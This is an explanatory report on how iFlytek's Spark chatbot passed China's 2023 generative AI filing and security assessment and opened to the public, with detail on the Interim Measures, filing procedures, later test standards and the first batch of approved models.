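# iFlytek's Spark model: passing China's generative AI filing and opening to the public in 2023

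## What was Spark, and which rules stood between it and the public?

iFlytek is a Chinese technology company with headquarters in Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, and shares that trade in Shenzhen. It made its name in speech recognition. In 2023 it brought out Spark (讯飞星火, in English also SparkDesk), a large language model together with the chatbot that runs on it, as a Chinese rival to ChatGPT. In the same months China was writing rules for exactly this kind of product. Seven government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. iFlytek had first shown Spark on 6 May. On 5 September, as Ma reported in *iFlytek's AI large language model service open to public* (2023), the company said that Spark was officially open to everyone after the relevant authorities had approved it.

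People were already using Spark in the four months before it opened to the public in September. What the opening changed therefore depends partly on how iFlytek had given them access and partly on what Chinese law counts as offering a service to the public.

### The company and its model

Spark mattered a good deal to iFlytek. In August 2023, the company reported in the summary of its half-year report, *2023年半年度报告摘要* (2023), that its net profit had fallen by 74% to about 74 million yuan. It attributed this mainly to spending on home-grown core technology and on the large model. It also noted that the United States had twice put it on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export certain technology without a licence. iFlytek presented its work with Huawei on Chinese computing hardware as its way around these restrictions, and described itself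 as part of China's "national team" in AI. Its largest single shareholder, with 10.7%, was the state-owned operator China Mobile.

Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's founder and chairman, said work on Spark began on 15 December 2022, according to Zhu (2023) in *iFlytek builds anticipation for homegrown ChatGPT alternative*. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two weeks earlier. At the launch in Hefei on 6 May, described by Ma (2023) in *iFlytek launches SparkDesk to rival ChatGPT*, Liu spoke to the model in Chinese and English, had it assess student essays and asked it for a story about Confucius at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Audience members could also ask it questions. Liu promised that by October Spark would beat ChatGPT in Chinese and equal it in English. Liu Cong of the iFlytek Research Institute was more guarded, telling Jiang in *iFlytek launches large language model SparkDesk* that large models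 still confused facts and made up historical ones.

iFlytek released two upgrades before September. Version 1.5, released on 9 June, improved question answering and mathematics and, by iFlytek's account, came with a mobile app. Version 2.0 came out on 15 August, the day the Interim Measures took effect, with stronger coding and the ability to work with images. TechNode's *iFlytek unveils updated LLM SparkDesk V2.0 and new product iFlyCode 1.0* (2023) describes Liu Cong using a companion programming assistant at the launch event to build a small program in about ten minutes.

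### How open was Spark before September?

From 20 April, iFlytek let designated testers use Spark, the first people outside the company to do so. From 6 May, anyone could apply. *iFLYTEK's AI iFLYTEK Starfire is now available for application* (2023), a blog post by an early user published that day, describes the procedure. Applicants registered an account, filled in a questionnaire with their name, phone number, company and position, and waited for a text message. The blogger was approved within a few minutes. This is only one case, but such a short review probably involved little selection.

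iFlytek gave developers access separately, and said it had connected a first group of more than 3,000, from 36 industries, at the May launch. It also built Spark into products it was already selling, including a study tablet for schoolchildren, so families who bought the tablet could use Spark without applying for access. iFlytek reported that the tablet's sales by value rose 136% in May and 217% in June from a year earlier.

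The record on the app is thin, and sources give different dates for its launch. Shortly before the June release, TechNode's *iFlytek to release apps based on SparkDesk large model on June 9* (2023) relayed a report that the company planned to let the public use open-ended questions, long dialogues and mathematics. iFlytek's *2023年年度报告*, its annual report for 2023, also dates the app to 9 June. But Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* gives 29 June as the date of a "high-profile launch". Both dates could be right, if iFlytek announced the app on the first and promoted it on the second. The app was in Apple's Chinese store by the end of July.

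Neither iFlytek nor any of these reporters recorded whether a person who downloaded the app that summer could simply register or still had to apply and wait, and later accounts don't settle it. China Daily's *iFlytek unveils latest version of its large language model* (2023) reports that the model went to designated users in April, launched in May and became "officially available to the public" in early September. TMTPost's *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin* presents it as news on 6 September that users can download Spark from any major app store and register. The word "officially" is consistent with two explanations. iFlytek may have dropped an application requirement that week, or the requirement may have mostly gone by June and the September change was to the service's official standing.

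There is also no count of users from before September. iFlytek reported that 850,000 developer teams joined its open platform in the two months after the launch, but that platform also offers speech recognition, translation and hundreds of other functions, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people used Spark.

### From recommendation algorithms to generative AI

When iFlytek showed Spark in May, two sets of rules already applied to services like it, and a third was in draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, helped write all three.

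The oldest of these rules are the provisions on algorithmic recommendation, which the CAC and three other bodies issued in December 2021 and which have applied since 2022. Despite their name, they cover more than recommendations. 解 and 赵 (2023), in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, a note by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, list five classes of algorithm under the provisions, including generation and synthesis. The provisions also created the algorithm filing (备案), in which a company enters the details of an algorithm in a CAC register.

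The CAC and two ministries then issued the deep synthesis provisions in November 2022, effective January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video, including cloned voices and swapped faces. The provisions extended the filing requirement from companies that run a service to companies that supply the underlying technology. iFlytek fitted both descriptions because it built the model and ran the chatbot.

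On 11 April 2023, nine days before the first testers got into Spark, the CAC published a draft of rules for generative AI in particular. It was strict. A second Han Kun commentary, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, compares it with the final text of 13 July, and the main differences are these:

| Matter | Draft of 11 April 2023 | Final text of 13 July 2023 |
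|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No express exemption | Outside the rules if the organisation offers no service to the mainland public |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers ensure that data are authentic, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
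| Users' identity | Providers verify real identities | No such duty in these rules |
| Illegal output | Providers retrain the model within three months to stop a recurrence | Providers correct the fault, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Penalties | Specific fines | No sums; penalties follow other laws |

Before the revision, the accuracy rule required services to generate only true content, which no language model of 2023 could do. Liu Cong had conceded as much about the technology at Spark's launch. The revised rule requires effective measures to improve accuracy, which a company can document. The revision also removed the requirement to verify users, but Duan and colleagues caution that a service may still have to do so under other internet rules.

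The final text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), also dropped the fines. Under Article 21, the authorities apply existing statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, some of which carry fines. Where those statutes have no relevant provision, officials may warn a provider, criticise it publicly and order it to correct the fault. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they may order it to suspend the service. Suspension probably worried a company about to launch a chatbot more than a fine did.

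### The public as the trigger

Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide "the public within the territory of the People's Republic of China" with services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content. In practice, that territory means the mainland. The article exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. Under these rules, iFlytek could have trained Spark, tested it internally and given it to its own staff indefinitely. Its duties began when it offered Spark to the public. They included the security assessment and algorithm filing that Article 17 requires for services able to sway or mobilise public opinion.

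These rules do not apply to a model that stays in the laboratory, but a company that meant to launch one had to consider them while building it. Article 7 requires providers to use training data and underlying models from lawful sources, to respect intellectual property and to have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. Article 19 lets the authorities ask a provider where its training data came from, how much there was and how workers labelled it. A public launch therefore opens earlier decisions to inspection, and a company that had ignored these requirements during training would find the problems hard to fix afterwards.

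The rules do not define "the public", and this question bears more directly on Spark's summer than any other part of them. 解 and 赵 warned clients in August 2023 that a closed or invitation-only test does not automatically fall outside Article 2, particularly once the number of testers reaches a certain scale. Selling only to businesses does not guarantee an exemption either. If a business customer offers the model to its own customers, for instance in a help-desk chatbot, a regulator may well treat that as a service to the public. Article 22 also counts a company that supplies a model through a programming interface as a provider. Under Article 20, the CAC can have services from abroad blocked if they break the rules, so a foreign company could not avoid the rules by keeping its servers outside China.

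On the two lawyers' reading, Spark probably fell under Article 2 on 15 August, since it had an app in Apple's store, thousands of connected developers and study tablets on sale. The questionnaire alone would not have exempted it. This is an inference from their reading of a new text, and the CAC may have been more relaxed about products that were already running while their makers prepared the paperwork. iFlytek told shareholders about the 15 August upgrade in its half-year summary but did not address this question or mention the filing. Clearly, a company could not assume that the rules didn't apply because its product was "still testing". To advertise a chatbot nationwide and accept every user, it needed the regulator's support.

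### The app removals of the summer

解 and 赵 write that on 31 July, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. They don't name the operator, but it was almost certainly Apple, because the notice they quote closely matches one that developers received from Apple. TechNode's *Apple widely removing generative AI apps from China's App Store* (2023) instead reports that more than 100 apps were removed on 1 August, and Shen gives the same date and a similar total.

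One of the removed apps was OpenCat, which ran on ChatGPT and whose developer posted Apple's message online. Another, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth on the store's paid-app chart. Apple told developers that their apps contained content illegal in China and that it was acting on government orders. It cited the deep synthesis provisions, in force since January. Pandaily's *Multiple AIGC Applications Have Been Removed from the Apple Store in China* (2023) instead attributed the removals to the approaching Interim Measures. The timing makes that plausible as a motive, but Apple did not need those measures as a legal ground.

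Apple also told developers that they needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but Duan and colleagues had written two weeks earlier that no law yet required a licence specifically for generative AI services. Apple most likely meant the ordinary licence for commercial telecommunications services, which many online businesses need whether or not they use AI. A small developer reselling access to ChatGPT would have had little chance of satisfying either the ministry or the CAC.

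Spark does not fit that description, since it ran on iFlytek's own model, but it disappeared with the rest. A source close to the regulators told the Chinese outlet China Star Market that the apps fell short in how they collected and used data, and that they would take a long time to return. Spark soon returned, after 12 hours according to TechNode and on Wednesday morning according to Shen. Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot stayed in the store throughout, though only people with an invitation code could use it. Nobody at Apple, Baidu or the CAC is on record as saying that the code protected Ernie Bot or that Spark disappeared because it was more open. On a website where listed companies answer investors, iFlytek explained that the app had gone through an update. It did not say what the update had changed, or whether anyone had asked for it.

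## What did a company have to do to pass the filing?

The legal basis for the filing is a single sentence, Article 17 of the Interim Measures. It says that anyone who provides a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or capacity for social mobilisation" must carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and complete the algorithm filing. The article does not specify what the assessment should contain, who reviews it, how long the review may take or whether the company must wait for the result before launching. The CAC worked out most of this in practice, and it had published very little of it when iFlytek announced on 31 August 2023 that Spark had completed the filing.

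### Which services have to file

The April draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI product before the public could use it. Duan and colleagues point out that the final text keeps this duty only for services that meet the public-opinion test. This narrowed the rule less than it might seem, because the test is broad. The Interim Measures do not define it, so lawyers turned to 2018 rules on security assessments from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Those rules cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, livestreaming and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

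The test probably covered any chatbot open to all users, although a company could argue that a chatbot falls outside this list because it answers one person at a time and hosts no public discussion. 解 and 赵 advised a broad reading. In their experience, a service could meet the test just by being open to unspecified users, even if nobody could post or comment on it. The American law firm Latham & Watkins (2023) concluded in a client alert from the same week, *中国人工智能监管新规*, that the definition could cover almost any internet information service.

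### What the assessment has to answer to

Article 17 is purely procedural. The provider's duties are in other articles, mainly Articles 4 to 15. The last column of the table shows where the documents in a later filing address each duty. It draws on an undated checklist from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, and on a 2024 technical standard described below. The pairing of duties with documents is an inference from what the documents cover.

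| Subject | Articles | What the provider must do | Matching document in a later filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4, 9, 14 | Uphold "core socialist values"; prevent banned output, from calls to overthrow the state to pornography and harmful falsehoods; stop illegal output, correct the model and report to the authorities | List of blocked keywords; test questions |
| Training data | 7 | Use lawful sources, respect intellectual property and work to improve the data's quality | Description of the training data; assessment report |
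| Labelling by human annotators | 8 | Write clear and workable labelling rules, check samples for accuracy and train the annotators | Labelling rules |
| Personal information | 7, 9, 11 | Have consent or another legal ground; collect nothing unnecessary from users; handle requests to see, correct or delete data | Privacy policy |
| Relations with users | 9, 10 | Sign a service agreement, publish who and what the service is for, and guard against minors becoming dependent on it | Service agreement |
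| Marking of generated content | 12 | Mark images, video and other output under the deep synthesis provisions | Assessment report |
| Complaints | 15 | Offer an easy channel, publish the procedure and response times, and report the outcome | Assessment report |

The heaviest of these duties is in Article 9, which makes the provider responsible as a "producer" of online content. Unlike a forum, a chatbot company cannot point to a user who wrote the illegal text. Latham & Watkins note that rules in force since 2020 forbid producers to make, copy or publish illegal information at all. A language model will sometimes produce such text whatever its maker does, so in practice the assessment has to consider how often this happens and how quickly the company reacts.

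Labelling means attaching descriptions to training examples during development so that the model can learn from them, while marking means telling the audience that a machine made the content. Latham & Watkins explain that under the deep synthesis provisions, all generated content must carry a mark that does not interfere with use, and content that could mislead the public needs a conspicuous one. Human-like dialogue and imitated voices need the conspicuous mark, which matters for a speech company like iFlytek.

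In August 2023 the "relevant state provisions" on the assessment were still mainly the 2018 rules, which predate chatbots of this kind. They require a company to show that it has safety managers and content reviewers, verifies users' identities, keeps logs, can stop illegal information from spreading, protects personal data, handles complaints and can help the authorities with enquiries. They do not require a test of a model's answers. The company may assess itself or hire an outside agency, and it submits the report to the local cyberspace office and the police through an online platform.

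解 and 赵 also describe separate assessments by the CAC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and warn clients that the different kinds are easily confused. They wrote on 22 August that the authorities had issued no detailed rules for assessing generative AI, but that assessments in practice already covered staffing, internal rules, data security and content review in depth. iFlytek announced on 31 August that it had passed.

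### Two filings with similar names

The algorithm filing is the older and lighter procedure. Sheehan and Du (2022) described the register behind it as a "mandatory registration system" for recommendation algorithms. A company first registers on the CAC's website, then enters details of the algorithm and the product that uses it. The two substantive documents are a statement of how the company organises responsibility for algorithm security and a self-assessment of the algorithm. By law the CAC has 30 working days to process the filing, but 解 and 赵 say it usually takes two to three months because officials often ask for corrections.

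iFlytek had already been through this procedure for at least one language model. In June 2023 the CAC published its first list of deep synthesis algorithms, with 41 entries, and Latham & Watkins note that Baidu and iFlytek each had a large-language-model algorithm on it. Baidu had filed as a service provider. iFlytek had filed as a technical supporter, meaning a supplier to other businesses. The filing may therefore not have covered the public chatbot, and iFlytek may have needed another entry for that. Still, an algorithm filing alone can't explain what changed for Spark at the end of August.

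The filing was more likely the generative AI service filing, which most lawyers call the large-model filing. The fullest account in English is *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Between April and June 2024, Bit Wise interviewed several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. They described a "dual registration system" in which companies normally completed the algorithm filing first, and those with a public-facing product then went on to the large-model filing. In the lawyers' experience, the algorithm filing was largely a formality, while the large-model filing involved repeated testing by the authorities.

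No article of the Interim Measures creates this second procedure. Bit Wise found that the CAC did not use the lawyers' name for it, and that the main official sign that it existed was a separate list of successful models. One lawyer said that practice came first and formal law-making might follow. *AI企业出海（二）* (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026), a guide for AI companies seeking investment, still names the two filings separately.

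### The large-model filing step by step

Guangzhou's guidance sets out the procedure in six steps:

1. The company reports to the cyberspace office of its province and obtains a filing form.
2. It gathers its documents according to the form and the points that the assessment covers.
3. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and prepares test accounts.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
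5. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If both are satisfactory, it forwards the application to the national CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's comments, and submits again.
6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical review. A successful company receives a filing number, which the CAC also publishes. An unsuccessful one has to file again.

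The guidance calls for two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content controls switched on and one without them, so that testers can see both what a customer would see and what the model does by itself. Guangzhou sets no time limit for either review. iFlytek has its headquarters in Hefei, so its provincial office would have been Anhui's, if the CAC already divided the work this way in 2023.

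The lawyers who talked to Bit Wise disagreed about parts of the process. Some said that a company applies on its own initiative, while others said that the CAC asks it to apply after the algorithm filing. Some described provincial offices that run their own tests, while others described offices that only pass documents to Beijing. Several had heard that the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. All agreed that the main concern was the content of the model's answers, and that a company might have to retrain its model several times before officials were satisfied.

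Few of these steps were public in August 2023. A company could find its duty to assess its own service, the 2018 list of topics and the website for algorithm filings. Bit Wise's interviews and guidance like Guangzhou's, which links to a CAC notice of April 2024, are the only sources for the filing form, the test accounts, the provincial test, the second review in Beijing and the model's filing number. The authorities had also not published any rule on how they would notify a company that it had passed.

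The dates also suggest that the review of Spark began before the Interim Measures took effect on 15 August. iFlytek made its announcement only 16 days later, which is hardly enough time for several rounds of testing and retraining. Officials were most likely already examining the first models under the draft measures or the older rules.

### What a test looks like in numbers

The pass marks became public later, on 29 February 2024, when TC260, a national committee for cybersecurity standards, released TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Companies that file are to assess their service using the document's methods and submit the assessment report.

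A company with a general chatbot must first build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Eight of these concern violations of core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 range from stolen trade secrets and invasions of privacy to unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Each of the first 17 risks needs at least 50 questions, and each of the other 14 needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

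The company then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, puts them to the model and has people judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, so on a sample of exactly 1,000, the model can give up to 100 bad answers and still pass. The company repeats the test with keyword matching and again with a classification model (software that sorts text into categories), each time with at least 1,000 questions and the same 90% threshold. Because the questions target the risks, ordinary users would see a much lower share of bad answers than the testers do.

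A separate test checks whether the model refuses the right questions. The company builds two question banks, one of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and one of at least 500 it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a chatbot that refuses every political question would fail, and a long list of blocked words is not enough to pass.

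People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of the whole collection, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. At least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-assessment. The company does the checks and the assessment itself or pays an agency to do them. The officials have not published the questions they ask when they log into the test accounts or the score they require.

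The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), on 25 April 2025. It took effect on 1 November. The figures for the question banks, samples and refusals are unchanged, but only the 90% pass rate remains in the main text. The rest moved to an appendix "for reference". The question banks must now also cover every language and every kind of output that the service offers.

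Neither document existed when Spark went through the filing. Even the first public draft, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), dates from 11 October 2023, almost six weeks after iFlytek's announcement. The figures therefore illustrate the kind of review that later developed around the filing, rather than the test that Spark passed. The later review may resemble that test, since iFlytek helped draft both final standards. Baidu, Baichuan and SenseTime, which also received clearance at the end of August 2023, helped draft the first. These companies knew what officials had asked of them and may have drawn on it when drafting.

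### A filing or a licence?

The official word for the procedure is 备案, which means putting something on record. A licence is 行政许可, an administrative permission. The Interim Measures use that term in Article 23, which requires a provider to obtain a licence where "laws and administrative regulations" require one for its service, but not in Article 17. Chen Xiaoxia, a lawyer at the Beijing firm Dacheng, concludes in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读* (2023) that a generative AI service in an ordinary field needs no special permission, though one in finance or medicine may. Duan and colleagues had read Article 23 the same way in July. The older rules support this reading, because they require a company to make its algorithm filing within ten working days after it starts the service, whereas a permit would normally be needed before the start.

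The process worked differently in practice. Latham & Watkins expected in August 2023 that both the algorithm filing and the security assessment would become preconditions for launching almost any AI product. One reason is that the deep synthesis provisions require an app store to check that a company has completed its assessment and filing before listing its app, so a company that wants to be listed cannot use the ten days' grace. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Bit Wise, wrote that regulators came to treat registration "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process". They withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

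Sheehan and Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, agree about the position in August 2023. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes that month's clearances as licences, which the CAC granted to 11 companies, and calls China the only country to require a licence for launching such services. Bit Wise contrasts Sheehan with Zhang, who wrote that many companies now merely register their assessments with local CAC offices. This contrast is misleading for Spark because the easing Zhang describes began in late 2023. Her evidence for the easing is a set of interviews with lawyers and scholars in December 2023.

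The two accounts differ on what came next. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's, at least for public chatbots, which still faced rounds of testing in spring 2024. But each account may be true of different companies. Guangzhou's guidance offers a lighter registration, with no security assessment report, to services that only call a model that has already passed. A start-up building on another company's model could therefore truthfully tell its lawyer that it only had to register.

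Although the process was legally a filing, iFlytek in effect needed permission to open Spark to everyone, and the company itself spoke of approval by the authorities.

The legal form still matters for a company whose model falls short. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the large-model filing, because it can adjust its model and try again for as long as it takes. The CAC publishes a list of the models that succeed, but not of those that don't. A company that keeps trying without success has no formal refusal, and so presumably nothing to appeal against.

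## How did iFlytek announce the filing and open Spark to everyone?

iFlytek made two announcements, five days apart. On Thursday 31 August 2023 it said that it was among the first companies to finish the filing under the Interim Measures. On Tuesday 5 September it said that the authorities had approved Spark and that the service was officially open to the public. Anyone who dates the opening to 31 August has merged the two. Eight other organisations did open their models that day, but iFlytek was not one of them.

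### What iFlytek claimed on 31 August

Ma (2023), in *iFlytek files in accordance with AI measures*, reported the first announcement before noon on the same day. iFlytek said it was in the "first batch" of Chinese companies to finish filing with the authorities, and that it expected local departments to notify the first approved companies within about a week.

These two claims are hard to reconcile, because iFlytek could hardly have had formal notice of its approval if officials had yet to notify the companies they had approved. Someone may have told it informally, or "finished filing" may have meant only that iFlytek had done its part and was waiting for the result. On a strict reading, iFlytek did not claim approval until 5 September.

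Alibaba Cloud, which develops the model Tongyi Qianwen, was also waiting for approval. According to China Daily, it said on 31 August that it had filed and expected local departments to release the first list of approved companies within one week. Two rivals are unlikely to have made the same forecast independently, so both were probably repeating what officials had told them. But Alibaba did not claim a place in the first batch, and it opened its model only on 13 September, after that week had passed. iFlytek did claim a place and opened after five days, so it had probably heard something from officials that Alibaba had not.

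Alibaba's wait also shows that a place on the CAC's June list of algorithms was not enough. TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023) names both iFlytek and companies affiliated with Alibaba as being on that list. iFlytek's claim therefore fits the generative AI service filing better, although iFlytek did not use that name.

### Eight models or eleven?

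Reports of the first batch disagree about its size. On 31 August Fan (2023) named eight organisations that had opened their models that day with official approval:

- the companies Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI and MiniMax
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory

But Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* counts eleven approved models in the first batch. It names only four of the organisations behind them, all of which are among Fan's eight.

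TMTPost reported that eleven companies and institutions obtained approval in late August, and that eight of their models were available to the public on 31 August. "First batch" can therefore mean either the models that officials had approved or the models that people could use. iFlytek's absence from the list of eight doesn't contradict its claim to be in the first batch, because it could have been among the eleven.

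It is uncertain which developers held the other three places. Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023) is a machine-translated summary of a broker's research note from 1 September. Citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, the broker wrote that three more models would open in addition to the eight: Spark, Tongyi Qianwen and Zhinao, the model of the security company 360. That would make eleven, but the broker did not present this as the full list, and wrote only that "more than ten" models would complete the filing one after another. Alibaba, the developer of Tongyi Qianwen, also described itself as still waiting, which is hard to square with having approval in August. Other developers may have held one or two of the three places.

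The evidence that Spark was one of the eleven in the first batch is stronger than for Alibaba's model, but it consists only of iFlytek's own statement and the timing of Spark's opening, which followed within the week. None of these reports lists all eleven names.

Two smaller counts also appeared in the press, but they covered launches rather than clearances, and a company could have clearance for some days before it opened to the public. The broker counted three companies (Baidu, Baichuan and SenseTime) that had announced both their filing and a full opening. On 6 September, Qian Tongxin (2023) counted five technology companies that had fully launched chatbots the week before, in *China’s IFlytek, 360 Release AI-Powered LLMs to Public*.

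iFlytek was early by any of these counts. The CAC had registered only 64 generative AI services by December 2023, as Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, reports from the regulator's own figures. A batch of eleven would be about a sixth of that year's total.

### Why did Spark open five days later?

iFlytek has given no reason in any of this coverage, but its first statement contains the most likely one. It was waiting for local officials to notify it. The gap also included a weekend, so 5 September was only the third working day after the announcement.

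The notice may have taken longer to reach iFlytek because it had to come through Anhui. If applications went through the provincial office, as in Guangzhou's guidance, the results may have come back the same way. Most of the eight organisations that opened on 31 August were in Beijing or Shanghai, the industry's two largest centres, and the news probably reached those cities before Hefei, where iFlytek was based.

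A slow office in Anhui can't explain the timing of 360, a Beijing company that gave the public full access to Zhinao on 5 September, the same day as iFlytek. Officials may instead have released the models in waves, one on 31 August and another early the following week. In *China’s AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 records from the Chinese registers, Zilan Qian suspects something similar on a larger scale and describes a "possibly state-coordinated influx" of developers in mid-2023.

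iFlytek may also have hoped to go sooner. STAR Market Daily, as the broker relayed it, reported that Spark had a tentative opening date of 1 September, and that 360 was still preparing its launch. If the newspaper was right, iFlytek missed its own date by four days. Late notice would explain that, but so would ordinary preparation for a large number of new users. The reports do not record when the notice reached the company.

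Even a few days' delay was a disadvantage in that market. On 6 September, the day after Spark's launch, Qian Tongxin reported that Ernie Bot had already attracted more than 6 million users since its opening, according to Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li.

### The launch on 5 September

iFlytek gave two figures with the news of the opening, which Ma reported that afternoon. It said that it had worked with more than 10,000 enterprises on ways to use Spark in their industries. It also counted more than 12,000 assistant applications, which are tools built on Spark for particular tasks such as marketing, programming or study. Ma does not report how many of the enterprises were paying customers and how many were only trying the model out.

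Both figures cover the period before the opening. iFlytek had introduced the assistants on 9 June, so developers had built some 12,000 of them in the three months before Spark was "officially" public. iFlytek reported that 27,000 developers had made 49,000 assistants by the end of 2023. That is fewer than two each on average, which suggests that many were small experiments. But the pace rose after the opening, from roughly 140 new assistants a day to more than 300. The opening probably helped, and version 3.0 of Spark, which iFlytek released in October, may have helped too.

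The number of people using the chatbot would be a better measure of the launch, but Ma, TMTPost and Qian Tongxin give no such figure for Spark to compare with Baidu's 6 million.

Liu Qingfeng, iFlytek's chairman, promised to build a personal AI assistant for every person and spoke of meeting society's urgent needs. A few days earlier, Robin Li had given a more practical reason for Baidu's opening. He said that access to hundreds of millions of internet users would bring Baidu a huge amount of human feedback and let it improve its model much faster. iFlytek stood to gain from the same kind of feedback once Spark opened.

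Investors hardly reacted. iFlytek's shares fell 0.9% on 6 September and closed at 51.89 yuan, according to Qian Tongxin. Baidu fell 1.6% and SenseTime 0.6%, while 360 ended the day flat. iFlytek's fall was small and similar to those of other AI companies, so it isn't evidence of how investors judged Spark. Investors had also known since 31 August that Spark would soon open to the public.

### Filed, passed or approved

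The companies chose different words for the authorities' part in all this:

| Company | Date | What it said about the authorities | Open to all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 31 August | Announced its filing together with the opening, according to the broker's note; China Daily relays only the opening | Yes |
| iFlytek | 31 August | It was in the first batch to finish filing | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 31 August | It had filed for approval and was waiting | No |
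| iFlytek | 5 September | The relevant authorities had approved the service | Yes |
| 360 | 5 September | Qian Tongxin reports no statement | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 13 September | The authorities had approved its registration | Yes |

Alibaba's wording of 13 September comes from Caixin's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). An approved registration is an apt description of a filing that worked like a permit. iFlytek used the language of filing in August and the language of approval in September. The change probably reflects the notice that arrived in between. "Approved" was also more useful commercially, because iFlytek sells to schools, hospitals and local governments, which are likely to care whether the state has accepted a product.

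As Ma reports them, the two statements contain very little that an outsider could check. iFlytek named the Interim Measures and claimed that Spark was among the early models to be approved. It did not name the authority that approved Spark or give the date of the decision or a filing number. It released no part of its security assessment and no test results, such as the share of harmful questions that Spark had refused. Nor did it mention any conditions or changes that officials had asked for, so its customers had no way of knowing whether there were any.

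iFlytek was not unusually secretive. The reports on Baidu, 360 and Alibaba contain no such details either, and Article 17 does not require a company to publish its assessment. What stands out is how freely iFlytek published other results. In August a research centre of the state news agency Xinhua had ranked Spark first among Chinese models, with the top score on two of four measures, for intelligence and for usefulness as a tool. In its annual report for 2023, iFlytek cited this ranking along with several others. It also reported that Spark had passed every item in a test of basic functions by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and had earned the institute's highest grade for compliance with a standard on trustworthy AI.

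The same report's chronology of Spark's first year goes from version 2.0 on 15 August to version 3.0 on 24 October, omitting both the filing and the public opening. A shareholder reading it would learn how Spark compared with GPT-3.5 but not that Spark had needed clearance from the state. iFlytek may have considered the filing no longer newsworthy by the time it published the report in April 2024.

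### The regulator's own list

The CAC first published its register of generative AI services on 2 April 2024, according to DataGuidance's *China*, so for seven months outsiders could not check iFlytek's claim against an official list. Each entry lists the model's name, the organisation that filed it, the territory and a registration number. The reports from August and September 2023 give no registration number for Spark, but readers can use its entry in the register to confirm the filing and see whether it went through Anhui.

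Zilan Qian explains that the register tracks families of models rather than individual versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share an entry. An entry for "Spark" would therefore not show which version officials had examined.

According to Zilan Qian, registration usually comes two to five months after filing. If the first batch took that long, iFlytek submitted Spark between about the end of March and the end of June, when the newest version was 1.5 or earlier. The public received version 2.0, which came out on 15 August. Officials may have also tested version 2.0 before approving the service, or they may have approved it largely based on earlier versions.

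## What happened to Spark's compliance after the launch?

On 24 October 2023, seven weeks after opening its state-approved chatbot Spark to the public, iFlytek presented version 3.0 at its developer festival in Hefei. Its shares fell almost 10% that day. TechNode linked the fall to reports that one of the company's study tablets for teenagers contained an article critical of Mao Zedong.

### The article on the study tablet

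Pandaily's *iFlytek Unveils Large Model “Spark 3.0” Amidst Stock Price Hitting Daily Limit* (2023) dates the parents' complaint to the weekend before the festival. According to Reuters' *Shares in China's iFlyTek tumble after reports AI-powered device criticised Mao*, social media users shared photos of a parent's complaint to iFlytek's customer service that the child's tablet had described Mao as "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. The Communist Party still officially venerates Mao as the founder of modern China. Reuters could not verify the story. iFlytek did not answer the agency's questions, though a customer service representative said the company had dealt with the incident.

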